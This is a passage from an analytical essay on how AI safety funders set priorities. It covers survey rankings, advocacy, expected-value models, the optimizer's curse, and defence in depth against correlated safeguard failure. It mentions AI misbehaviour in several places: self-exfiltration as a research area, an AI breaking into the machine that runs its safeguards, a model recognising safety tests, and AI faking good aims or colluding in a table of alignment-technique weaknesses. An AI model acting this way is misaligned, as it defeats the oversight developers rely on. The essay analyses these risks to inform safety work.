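The next five areas were safety when agents interact (17.63), how language models reason (17.50), checking and applying interpretability methods (17.50), methods of evaluation (17.40) and controlling untrusted models (17.00). O'Brien and colleagues say that all fifteen averaged at least 4 on both questions, but the first two of these five scored only 3.86 and 3.50 for tractability. Two lower-ranked areas, communication between AI agents and aligning AI with the values of different groups, did average at least 4 on both. Mathematical theories of why deep learning works ranked near the bottom.

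The survey's summary also says that respondents rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. The detailed results list nine:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to models and securing their interfaces | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Securing the supply chain for hardware and software | 4.57 | 3.00 |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 |
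| Preventing a model from copying itself out of its developer's control | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Protecting model weights and encryption keys | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Running models in isolated, encrypted environments | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Detecting tampered models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Getting a model to reveal what it knows | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Using weaker AI systems to train stronger ones in steps | 4.00 | 3.22 |

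Only two areas scored below 3, the neutral answer, so "not tractable" is too strong a description. Most respondents were unsure or mildly optimistic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these areas need larger programmes lasting several years. If so, work in them may be effective only above a minimum scale. But the survey had no question about what $100 million would achieve, so its results can't show whether a larger programme would be good value.

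The rankings are less precise than they look. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had given it a 4 instead of a 5, it would have dropped to third. Multiplying the scores is also questionable, because a 5 means stronger agreement than a 4, but not that the work would prevent 25 per cent more harm. Numbering the same five answers from 0 to 4 would have moved methods of evaluation above research on how language models reason. The top area's score is less than five times the bottom area's, but the real difference in value could be far larger.

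Different people also rated different areas, so an area with more generous raters would rank higher. O'Brien and colleagues invited researchers who had published in each area and collected their answers anonymously, so nobody can check how much respondents favoured their own work. One respondent worried that research on the top-ranked area could also speed up AI capabilities, a danger that neither question covered.

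The averages can also hide disagreement. Respondents disagreed most about building AI with mathematically provable safety, which ranked 45th. They also disagreed strongly about reverse-engineering a network's features and circuits, the kind of interpretability that Google DeepMind later largely abandoned. They agreed most about finding hidden abilities, which also had the most raters. The results for finding hidden abilities, monitoring agents and methods of evaluation deserve the most confidence.

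The answers are also old. Anthropic's models have since passed most of the quick biology tests, so useful tests of that kind may now cost much more. The agents' attack on Hugging Face suggests that the high score for monitoring was well judged. Coefficient Giving's grants for technical safety research also rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). An extra $10 million would have increased the 2024 total by 22 per cent but the 2025 total by only 6 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues hoped to create a version that experts could update continuously, but there seems to be no newer survey of similar breadth.

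### Dickens's case for policy advocacy

The survey left out governance, so it can't show whether a funder should prefer monitoring AI agents to lobbying for a law. Michael Dickens argued for lobbying in a review commissioned by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. It had asked for neglected projects across AI safety, but he narrowed the search to two areas: advocacy about the risk of human extinction from AI, and making advanced AI go well for animals. He chose four top ideas:

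- Talk to policymakers about extinction risk.
- Draft laws that would reduce it.
- Persuade AI companies to train their models to consider animal welfare.
- Work out how to protect animals after AI has transformed society.

Dickens favors advocacy mostly because it is neglected. He thinks technical research gets much more money than policy work, though he did not seriously try to measure the difference. Within policy, he cites an estimate from LinkedIn data that there are three times as many researchers as advocates. If both kinds of work are equally important and tractable, the logarithmic formula makes another advocate worth three times as much as another researcher. Research and advocacy also complement each other, since a policy proposal does nothing until someone turns it into a bill and persuades politicians to pass it. Dickens points out that asking a politician to sponsor a finished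 bill is easier than asking them to write one, and that specialist lawyers can do most of the drafting.

Dickens also argues that waiting for better policy research could easily take too long. Ideally, researchers would spend 10 to 20 years working out good policies before anyone lobbied for them, but he puts the chance of AI radically transforming society within five years at 25 to 75 per cent.

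The most obvious objection to strong regulation is that it is politically impossible. Dickens admits that it is unpopular in Congress and with the Trump administration, but says it is popular with the public. He also cites SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's legislature passed and its governor vetoed, as evidence that a win may be close. But a near miss in one state is little evidence that Congress would pass strong regulation, let alone that governments would agree to the global moratorium on frontier development that he considers the best outcome.

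Advocacy could also backfire. Dickens believes some of it already has, because telling people how important AI would be encouraged them to build it. He suggests talking about the danger instead. He found that peaceful protests tend to increase public support for a cause, and infers that milder advocacy is unlikely to do harm, though he has no direct evidence of this. Some people he respects think advocacy backfires by default, and he says he doesn't understand why.

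A third objection is that American rules could slow careful developers and help reckless ones elsewhere. Dickens thinks this can be avoided and is a reason to prefer global agreements, but he doesn't argue the point in detail.

Counting advocates also ignores how much political experience they have. He cites a 2009 book on lobbying, which found that most factors couldn't predict whether a campaign would succeed, but that one of the best predictors was how many of its lobbyists had worked in government. A newcomer may therefore achieve far less than the three-to-one ratio suggests, and the main shortage may be of people with political experience. He suggests hiring generalist lobbyists, which a funder could try without waiting for AI safety researchers to learn how government works.

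Dickens's argument about animals shows how much a ranking can depend on one assumption. He supposes that AI aligned with human values would have a 20 per cent chance of being bad for animals, and the review's summary says that work on this problem receives less than 5 per cent of AI safety's resources. If the problem is a fifth as important as the rest of AI safety and gets a twentieth of the money, the next dollar spent on it does four times as much good. This assumes the two are equally tractable, which Dickens gives reasons to doubt. One is that if today's training methods stop working on much more capable systems, training those systems to care about animals will fail too.

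Dickens spent three months on the review, has no background in policy, and warns that some of his recommendations depend on strong assumptions. The review is best read as a good argument for testing more advocacy, since he never closely compared advocacy with technical projects.

### Models of cost-effectiveness

A funder can also estimate a project's value directly. A simple model multiplies four quantities:

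Good per dollar = V × P × r / C

Here *V* is what a catastrophe would destroy, *P* is its probability, *r* is the fraction of that probability the project would remove, and *C* is the project's cost. Suppose that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that a $100 million programme would remove a thousandth of that risk. The programme would save 800,000 lives on average, at $125 each. If it removed only a hundred-thousandth, each life would cost $12,500. By common estimates, the best malaria charities save a life for a few thousand dollars, so the programme could be much better or clearly worse, depending mainly on *r*, which nobody has measured.

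When a funder compares two projects that address the same catastrophe, *V* and *P* are the same for both, so they cancel out. People who disagree about the size of the risk, or about how much future generations matter, can still agree on which project is better value by comparing what share of the risk each would remove per dollar. But these estimates are so rough that the highest one is likely to be too high.

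A slowdown is different because it has a downside that depends on *V*. Dickens wants a model of this that includes the chance of catastrophe, how much delay would reduce it, other threats to humanity, and the value of future people. Suppose advanced AI would prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. If only people alive today count, a one-year delay has to reduce the chance of extinction by almost 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile. If future people also count, and they would outnumber people alive today 100 to 1, a reduction of 0.004 points is enough. This is why Dickens thinks the benefits lost through delay matter little to anyone who gives future generations substantial weight.

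If pandemics, nuclear war and similar dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, and advanced AI would eliminate them, a year's delay must reduce the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, no matter how many future people we count. Dickens doubts that including these threats would change the answer, because most people who study them think AI is 10 to 100 times as dangerous as all the others combined. He hasn't built the full model, but his rough calculation, which he described as written on the back of "a very small envelope", favoured talking to policymakers over public protests.

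### How funders choose in practice

Most donors don't use any of these methods. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* argues that they tend to choose causes because of familiarity, an emotional connection or recent events, and so miss better opportunities. Coefficient Giving has historically tried to equalise marginal returns instead, which means moving money between its funds until the next dollar would do as much good in one as in another. The same rule favoured problem A until its spending reached $67 million.

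The CEO's letter explains why Coefficient Giving was moving away from this rule in 2026. Many of its best grants had gone to organisations that didn't exist until its staff recruited a founder. Comparing the value of the next dollar across existing applicants would never have found them, and staff had to spend time searching long before there was anything to fund. This is another case of work that produces results only above a minimum scale. The letter also warns funders against thinking they have all the answers and treating grantees like subcontractors.

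Coefficient Giving says it has no single theory of change for AI and is funding a range of projects that look useful in many possible futures. But its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports a $160 million grant, the funder's largest for AI safety so far, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Irving helped develop debate, a method in which AI systems criticise each other's reasoning so that a person can judge it. Debate came only 32nd in the expert survey. The grant and the survey don't necessarily conflict, because Resolution may work on other methods, and a large organisation may achieve things that $10 million over two years could not.

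Decisions have also become faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so each grantmaker's judgement matters more. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The funder says it still rejects good proposals to leave room for more important ones.

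A reader of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* doubted that a shortage of grantmakers was limiting Coefficient Giving's funding. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, and asked why Coefficient Giving needed more staff to fund them. The author replied that an organisation could be doing good work and still have a funding gap. It might want other donors, fall below Coefficient Giving's minimum rate of return, or be waiting for another review. A rejection or delay therefore doesn't show that Coefficient Giving considers a project harmful or useless.

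Coefficient Giving publishes a list of ideas for new organisations that it endorses but does not score. *Build something important* says that a grantmaker has thought about each idea and wants to fund it. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, also from Coefficient Giving, adds that perhaps most activities that would make advanced AI go better have no significant project working on them. Its examples include policy advocacy in countries that others have neglected, which partly supports Dickens. An endorsement shows that a proposal has a good chance of attracting money, but outsiders can't check the reasoning as they could with a published estimate.

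Coefficient Giving's choices matter most because it is the largest funder. *AI safety funder bulletin* roughly estimates its funding for 2026 at $1 billion, compared with about $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. These three accounted for about nine-tenths of the total the bulletin could estimate, though some money may be counted twice.

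Smaller funds choose grants in different ways. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which expected to give about $30 million, temporarily hires people to spend a month or two investigating applicants. Its main donor, the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, favours restrictions on AI such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. Manifund gives money to selected people, called regrantors, who can hand it out on their own judgement, sometimes within days.

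Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* defends its approach by citing an early success. In 2023 four regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the programme's value because most of the benefit of giving comes from rare hits. But a donor also needs to know how much Manifund spent on all its grants. Winning a larger grant later shows that another funder was impressed, but it doesn't show that the group made AI safer.

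The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is more formal. It says its Alignment Project awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, with a maximum of £1 million each. UK AISI also says the project deliberately concentrated on areas that the AI safety community underrates, which is a judgement about neglectedness. The project's first agenda went into most detail on debate and other ways to supervise very capable AI systems, but UK AISI also invited proposals on problems outside the agenda.

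UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says researchers normally receive funding monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones. This arrangement lets the institute notice a failing project early, but it suits work with visible intermediate steps better than work that may produce nothing until a breakthrough. UK AISI also says it can't publish all its research aims and methods because the work is sensitive, so outsiders can see only part of how it sets priorities.

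### Choosing a problem to work on

In his 1986 talk "You and Your Research", the Bell Labs mathematician Richard Hamming described a simple test of how researchers spend their time. He asked a group of chemists at lunch what the important problems in their field were, and some time later he asked which of those problems they were working on. Finally he asked why they were doing work that they didn't think was important or likely to lead to anything important. They stopped welcoming him at their table, but one chemist later said he had thought about the question all summer.

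Hamming considered a problem important only if someone had a reasonable way to attack it. He said that physicists at Bell Labs ignored time travel and antigravity, despite the huge rewards for success, because nobody had any idea how to begin. His idea of importance therefore included tractability, but it left out neglectedness. If every AI safety researcher gave the same answer to his question and acted on it, the chosen problem would soon be crowded, and the next researcher might do more good elsewhere.

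A researcher also has to consider personal fit, meaning how good they would be at a kind of work compared with other people. Suppose an average researcher does twice as much good in area A as in area B. Someone who would be average in A but three times as productive as average in B would do more good in B. A funder can move money between areas quickly, but a researcher may need years to become equally good at something new, and that delay matters more if advanced AI is close.

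The value of taking a job also depends on who would do it otherwise. If the runner-up would be 95 per cent as good, the person hired directly adds only the other 5 per cent, although the runner-up can then do something else. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that when a strong candidate turns down an offer, the result is usually one fewer grantmaker rather than a slightly worse one. That makes the job unusually valuable for someone who would be good at it.

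Fit is hard to judge in advance. When Coefficient Giving hired Lewis Bollard in 2015 to lead its farm animal work, it said publicly that he might be too inexperienced. It now considers him one of its great successes, though it has less reason to publicise appointments that went badly. Enjoyment matters too. A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker thinks the job is underrated, but warns that the work is largely invisible, leaves little time to study a subject in depth and involves turning people down. Someone who loves research may do more good by staying in it, even if the average grantmaker is more valuable than the average researcher.

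## Why does the top-ranked option tend to disappoint?

A funder who backs their top-ranked project will usually find that it does less good than expected, even if they are no more likely to overrate a project than to underrate it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and proposed a correction.

### How choosing the highest estimate selects for luck

Suppose a funder compares ten projects without knowing that each would do exactly 5 units of good. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that their random errors average zero. The errors have a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between 4 and 6. The funder picks the project with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest positive error because the projects are equally good. The largest of ten such errors averages about 1.5, so on average the funder expects 6.5 units and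 gets 5. The average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and about two with thirty, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The curse is weaker when the best option is far ahead of the others. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values a fixed distance apart. When that distance was one standard deviation of the error, the best option had the highest estimate 73 per cent of the time, and the average disappointment was 0.54. At three standard deviations, the figures were 98 per cent and 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader noticed the mistake.

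An overestimate doesn't always lead to a bad choice, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). If all the estimates are equally rough, the top project is still the best bet, but the funder should expect less from it. The error matters when the funder compares the top project with an option outside the list. In the example above, a funder who turned down a reliable 6 units elsewhere to back the top project would end up 1 unit worse off.

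When some options' estimates are rougher than others, ranking by estimate can put them in the wrong order. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box had a fairly accurate label of 50. The other nine held 45 coins each but had unreliable labels ranging from 36 to 60. Anyone who chose the box with the highest label got 45 coins instead of about 50. The expert survey's top research area could have the same problem, since only three people rated its importance.

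*The best cause will disappoint you*, by the blogger titotal, describes a larger simulation with 30 charities. Half were well studied, and half were speculative, with estimates whose errors were four times as large. The speculative charities were no better on average, but one of them ranked first 93 per cent of the time. Choosing the top-ranked charity was wrong in about 70 per cent of the runs, and always choosing the best-looking well-studied charity saved nearly twice as many lives. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worried that people make this mistake when they compare giving cash to poor people with AI safety research, whose value is much more uncertain.

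### Correcting the estimates

The correction is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, which is what the funder would expect of such a project before studying it. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the formula is:

Corrected value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean

α = (prior SD)² / ((prior SD)² + (error SD)²)

SD stands for standard deviation. The weight α is close to 1 when the estimate is precise and close to 0 when it is rough. Suppose that projects of a certain kind are worth 2 units on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and that a funder is comparing two of them:

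| Project | Estimate | Error SD | Weight α | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative | 10 | 4 | 4 / (4 + 16) = 0.2 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 |
| Well studied | 6 | 1 | 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8 | 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2 |

The speculative project looked much better before the correction but is the worse bet. Under these assumptions, it still has about a one in five chance of being the better project.

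When titotal applied the formula to the 30 charities, the choice between the leading speculative charity and the leading well-studied one was right about 75 per cent of the time. But the simulation used the correct prior and error sizes, which a real funder has to guess. Errors that affect all the options alike weaken the curse, so a funder who ignores this will correct too much. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's objective, such as estimating the winner's value accurately or avoiding regret over the choice.

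### Where the prior comes from

An organisation that runs many experiments can estimate the prior from its own results. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues describe one such method in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026). They tested it at Meta, where the experiments chosen for launch often had exaggerated results.

AI safety funders have few past cases with measured outcomes, so their priors depend more on judgement. Karnofsky gives the example of BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers by users' reviews. The site treats each beer as if it had ten extra reviews with the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews scores only 3.97, while one with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88. The site didn't justify the number ten, and Karnofsky recalled that its rankings had changed dramatically when it reduced the number.

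Even the right comparison group for a charity is debatable. A deworming charity could be compared with other deworming charities, with all health charities or with charities in general. One of Karnofsky's readers, David Barry, showed how much the assumed spread in costs matters. He took a programme that supposedly saved a life for $100 and assumed that it was among the best 5 per cent of its kind. Leaving aside a few extremes, if the cheapest and most expensive charities of that kind differ by a factor of 10,000, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500, compared with $260 if they differ by a factor of 10.

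A funder can avoid some of this argument by checking how much the prior would have to change to alter the decision. In the table above, the well-studied project stays ahead unless the prior's standard deviation is above about 3.7 or its mean is above about 4.7. The funder then only has to decide whether projects vary that much or are that good on average. Most programmes in other fields have little measurable effect, which is a reason to expect a low mean but weaker evidence about the spread in a young field.

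GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, relies partly on case-by-case discounts. For instance, it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups of one experiment. GiveWell thinks its close scrutiny already reduces the curse. titotal is not fully convinced, because one charity can remain much more uncertain than another after equally careful study.

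### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky criticised donors who calculate the expected value of each option from rough guesses and choose the highest. Suppose you can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but you make a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If you took that guess literally, you would let the child drown. Charities would also have a reason to hide details that might lower donors' estimates if donors decided this way.

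Karnofsky's most striking example is a stranger who demands money and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if you refuse. However unlikely the threat, the stranger can name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile. Suppose that the value of your actions has averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and that someone claims an action is worth *X*. If the likely error is as large as the claim itself, the corrected value is:

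X / (X² + 1)

The larger an unsupported claim is, the less it should then influence you. A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001.

Toby Ord of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, agreed that estimates need correcting but said that a bell curve was the wrong prior for such cases. A bell curve treats extremely valuable actions as practically impossible. If a few actions are thousands of times better than average, a high estimate with some evidence behind it should be lowered less than a bell curve would imply.

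Karnofsky objected to charities that point to the size of the stakes without giving good reasons to think they can help. He didn't claim that his argument rules out work to prevent human extinction. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's post, commented that maximising expected value could be the right goal even though explicit calculations are usually a misleading way to pursue it.

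### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014) describes two ways to make such decisions. Sequence thinking puts a best guess for every factor into one model and accepts the answer. The earlier calculation that an AI safety programme might save a life for $125 is an example. Cluster thinking combines the conclusions from several separate perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects. It limits the influence of an uncertain perspective, however large the benefit it implies.

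In an example from Karnofsky, a sequence thinker compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. They halve the vaccine estimate twice. They cut the space estimate by 95 per cent, 75 per cent, 80 per cent and 95 per cent, to allow for speculation, weak organisation, doubtful experts and a poor track record. Together, these cuts divide the space estimate by 8,000 and the vaccine estimate by 4. The space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, which is easy to reach by imagining enough future people. A cluster thinker counts the space calculation as one uncertain point in that charity's favour and chooses vaccines.

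Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking leads to better decisions because one missing or badly wrong factor can't determine the result. He notes that good forecasters tend to combine several models and distrust any model that gives an extreme answer. But he recommends sequence thinking for exploring ideas, because other people can check each step and because it can lead to conclusions that conventional wisdom would reject.

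His readers raised two serious objections. Helen Toner said that someone who produces a new argument whenever an old one fails may be rationalising. Wiblin imagined scientists discovering that the universe is 10²² times larger than we thought. A cluster thinker who had already given a space charity the maximum score for potential wouldn't change their decision. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often but that its failures come in the cases that matter most.

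A cap on the weight given to uncertain arguments is easier to defend if better evidence can raise it. In Wiblin's example, the discovery would make successful colonisation more valuable without making the charity more likely to achieve it. Strong evidence that the charity could succeed should change a cluster thinker's mind. Similarly, everyone may agree that an AI catastrophe would be enormous but still doubt that a particular safety project would prevent one.

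### Hits-based giving

Two years later, in *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) defended funding projects with little evidence. He said Open Philanthropy was willing to support work with more than a 90 per cent chance of failure if the potential benefit was large enough.

Open Philanthropy cited several successes that could have made up for many failures. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which some people credit with saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick was reportedly the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. These examples don't show how many similar grants failed, and Karnofsky acknowledged that remembering only the successes could bias his view. He also argued that philanthropists are well placed to take such risks because they don't need to make a profit or justify every decision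 to a wide audience.

Under this approach, a funder doesn't require strong evidence, expert agreement or a case that it can fully explain in writing. It also accepts some conflicts of interest, because the people who understand a neglected idea best may be the grantmaker's friends. Karnofsky admitted that this carries a real risk of overconfidence. To guard against this, he recommended studying a field deeply, looking for the best counterarguments and considering how much damage a misguided project could do.

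A funder can practise hits-based giving and still correct for the optimizer's curse, though the two seem to conflict. Suppose 1 project in 100 is a hit worth 1,000 units and the rest are worth 1 unit each. A funder likes 80 per cent of the hits and 10 per cent of the others. Only about 7 per cent of the projects they like are hits, but those they like are worth 76 units on average, compared with 11 for a project chosen at random. The funder should expect 76 units from a project they like, not 1,000, and should still fund it.

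The two approaches are compatible only if large hits exist and the grantmaker can recognise them better than chance. If this grantmaker liked 10 per cent of the hits and 10 per cent of the rest, their choices would be no better than random. It takes a long time to find out whether a grantmaker is skilled. Over 20 grants, the skilled grantmaker has a 21 per cent chance of funding no hits, while one who chose at random would have an 82 per cent chance. Twenty failures in a row are a reason for concern but don't prove bad judgement.

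### When an intervention might do harm

The hits in this example are rare, and the failures do no damage. But many AI safety projects could make things worse, for example by speeding up dangerous research, so a rough estimate may get the direction of the effect wrong as well as its size.

In titotal's simulation, the true effects averaged zero, so half the charities did harm. Suppose one of them appears to save 250 lives per $1 million. If it is well studied, the correction reduces this to 200 lives and leaves almost no chance that the charity does harm. If it is speculative, the corrected figure is 50 lives, with a 29 per cent chance that the charity does harm. The speculative charity's expected value is still positive, but a funder would be wise to start small and look for evidence of harm before spending more.

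Some philosophers think we can't predict even whether most long-run effects will be good or bad. In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), James Lenman argued that our actions have vast unforeseeable consequences, partly because they affect who is born and who their descendants will be. If these consequences outweigh everything we can foresee, we can't tell which actions do more good than harm.

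A common reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out. Helping a stranger across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might not helping, and we have no reason to think either choice is more likely to do so. Hilary Greaves accepts this reply for such cases in "Cluelessness" (2016), but argues that it fails when we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and don't know how to weigh them. Whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer is an example.

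Suppose that slowing AI would do either 10 units of good or 10 units of harm, and that reasonable people put the chance of good at 40 to 65 per cent. The expected value then ranges from −2 to +3. One response is to act on a best guess, because a funder has to do something with the money and doing nothing also has unknown long-run effects. Critics reply that a single number would be false precision, and that neither option is clearly better.

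Karnofsky offers another response. He expects most of a donation's impact to come from factors nobody has considered, and thinks that expert opinion and common-sense morality often predict whether these factors will help or harm. His view is hard to test and gives less guidance when experts disagree. A funder can also look for projects that make sense whether faster or slower AI progress is safer. Better methods for detecting sabotage by AI systems, for example, would probably be useful in both cases.

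### When to pay for more information

A funder can sometimes run a trial before choosing. Suppose it has $10 million, and its favourite option reliably does 5 units of good per $1 million, or 50 in total. A speculative alternative has a 20 per cent chance of doing 20 units per $1 million and otherwise does nothing. The alternative averages 4 units per $1 million, so the favourite looks better.

Now suppose that a $1 million trial would show whether the alternative works. If it does, the funder spends the other $9 million on it and gains 180 units. If it doesn't, the money goes to the favourite and gains 45. The expected total is:

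0.2 × 180 + 0.8 × 45 = 72 units

The trial therefore adds 22 units, even though it does no good directly and probably won't change the decision. Even an unreliable trial is worthwhile. If it gives a good result for 80 per cent of ideas that work and 20 per cent of those that don't, the expected total is still about 59 units.

This is why a commenter in *Given the optimizer’s cause, how do I optimally pick a cause area?* argues that highly uncertain but promising options can be good subjects for research. It is usually best to investigate the options near the top of the list, because those results are most likely to change the decision. A trial is worthless if no result could change the decision. If the favourite did 25 units per $1 million, the funder would choose it whatever the trial found, and the $1 million spent on the trial would be wasted.

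Trials are also worth less when time is short. Suppose money spent on the favourite today would certainly come in time to help, but each year of waiting brings a 20 per cent chance that it will be too late to do any good. A perfectly accurate two-year trial then has an expected total of 46 units, less than the 50 from backing the favourite immediately. If the yearly chance were 10 per cent, the total would be 58 and the trial would still be worthwhile. Two funders can therefore disagree about whether to run a trial just because they disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive.

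A faster trial can be better than a more accurate one. At the 20 per cent yearly risk, the unreliable trial would have an expected total of 56 units if it took three months, 10 more than the perfect two-year trial.

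## When should effort be concentrated, and when spread?

A funder that has corrected its estimates still has to decide whether to put all its money into the best project or divide it among several. If the projects are safeguards against the same disaster, the funder has a special reason to divide the money, because one safeguard may catch what another misses.

### The case for stacking safeguards

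Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, objects to the idea that alignment has a single solution, without which everyone is doomed. Engineers add large safety margins and spare supports so that a bridge stands even if part of it fails, instead of trying to build one that is indestructible. Computer security experts, who face deliberate attackers, usually overlap several defences and pay people to try to break in, rather than try to prove that a system is secure. This strategy, called *defence in depth*, means that harm occurs only if every safeguard fails.

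Millidge divides AI safeguards into three groups. Alignment methods try to give an AI good aims, constraints limit its abilities (for example, by restricting its computing power), and containment stops an AI with bad aims from acting on them. A developer can use all three on the same system.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that no single brilliant idea will make AI safe, even if an AI does the searching. He adds that people need time to put safeguards in place. Researchers knew by 1996 that MD5, a method for checking whether anyone has altered a file, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used MD5 in 2020. A safety method discovered at the last minute could similarly come too late for developers to install it.

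Barak thinks detecting dangerous users is even more important than training models to refuse them. Someone who wants help with a weapon has to get past a refusal only once, but has to avoid detection on every request. If a monitor flags 5 per cent of dangerous requests and the person needs to make 50, they have only an 8 per cent chance of going undetected. However, this assumes that each request has an independent chance of being flagged. If the person finds a wording that the monitor can't detect, they can use it for all 50 requests.

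### Common-cause failure

Suppose that three safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together only 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance of a *common-cause failure*, one fault that defeats all of them, such as an AI breaking into the computer they all run on. The chance that every safeguard fails is then:

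P(all fail) = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

Here *c* is the chance of the common cause, *q* is each safeguard's chance of failing without it, and *n* is the number of safeguards. If each safeguard still fails 10 per cent of the time overall, *q* is about 5.3 per cent, and all three fail together 5.01 per cent of the time, about 50 times as often as three independent safeguards would.

A fourth safeguard of the same kind would reduce the risk only from 5.01 to 5.00 per cent. But a safeguard that the common cause can't affect would halve the risk, even if it failed half the time. An unreliable safeguard can therefore reduce the risk more than a reliable one if it doesn't share the existing safeguards' weaknesses.

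Millidge concedes that a powerful enough AI might defeat every safeguard at once. He doubts this would happen in practice, because the AI wouldn't know about all the safeguards and couldn't easily find out without setting off an alarm. This argument looks weaker now that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has learned to recognise safety tests. Researchers also publish many of their methods, and AI models learn from published text. His other argument, that constraints leave an AI less able to attack the remaining safeguards, is more convincing, but developers have a commercial reason to avoid constraints that make their models less useful.

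Safeguards can also fail together because the same people run them. Suppose a company has ten monitors that each raise 30 alarms a day, but only enough staff to investigate 100 of the 300. The staff must ignore two-thirds of the alarms, any of which may be real. Adding an eleventh monitor would make this worse unless the company also hired more investigators.

### Which alignment techniques fail together?

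Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined whether the main alignment techniques have the same weaknesses. They chose seven techniques:

- *Human feedback:* people rate an AI's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.
- *AI feedback:* another AI rates the answers, using rules that people have written.
- *Weak-to-strong training:* a weaker supervisor trains a stronger AI, in the hope that the AI will do better than its supervisor.
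- *Debate:* a person judges between two AI systems that argue opposite sides.
- *Representation engineering:* researchers find patterns of activations linked to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
- *Scientist AI:* developers build an AI that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.
- *Iterated amplification:* a person divides a hard task into easier ones for weak AI systems, then uses the combined results to train a stronger AI.

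They also chose seven conditions that might defeat more than one technique, and used arguments and published research to judge each of the 49 combinations. In the table below, × means the condition could defeat the technique, – means it probably couldn't, and ? means it's unclear.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Repr. engineering | Scientist AI | Amplification |
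|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost | – | – | – | ? | – | × | × |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in a sudden jump | × | × | × | × | – | ? | – |
| AI learns early in training to fake good aims | × | × | × | – | × | – | – |
| AI systems collude | – | × | × | × | – | ? | – |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | × | × | × | × | – | – | – |
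| Judging work is no easier than doing it | × | × | × | × | – | – | – |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over safely | × | × | × | × | × | – | × |

The three techniques that are easiest to adopt share five weaknesses, largely because they all rely on today's standard way of training AI. A company that combined them would get much less protection than it might expect. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses but are harder to adopt, mostly because the resulting systems would probably be less capable. Dung and Mai call this kind of drawback a safety tax. As an extreme example, building only AI as weak as the systems of 2010 would be safe, but few developers would agree to this.

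Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining debate with ordinary training and then adding representation engineering, because only the last weakness in the table clearly affects both. They also recommend more research on that weakness, since it affects every technique except Scientist AI. They suggest that governments fund Scientist AI, because companies are unlikely to pay for it themselves. They also recommend keeping some techniques in reserve in case conditions change.

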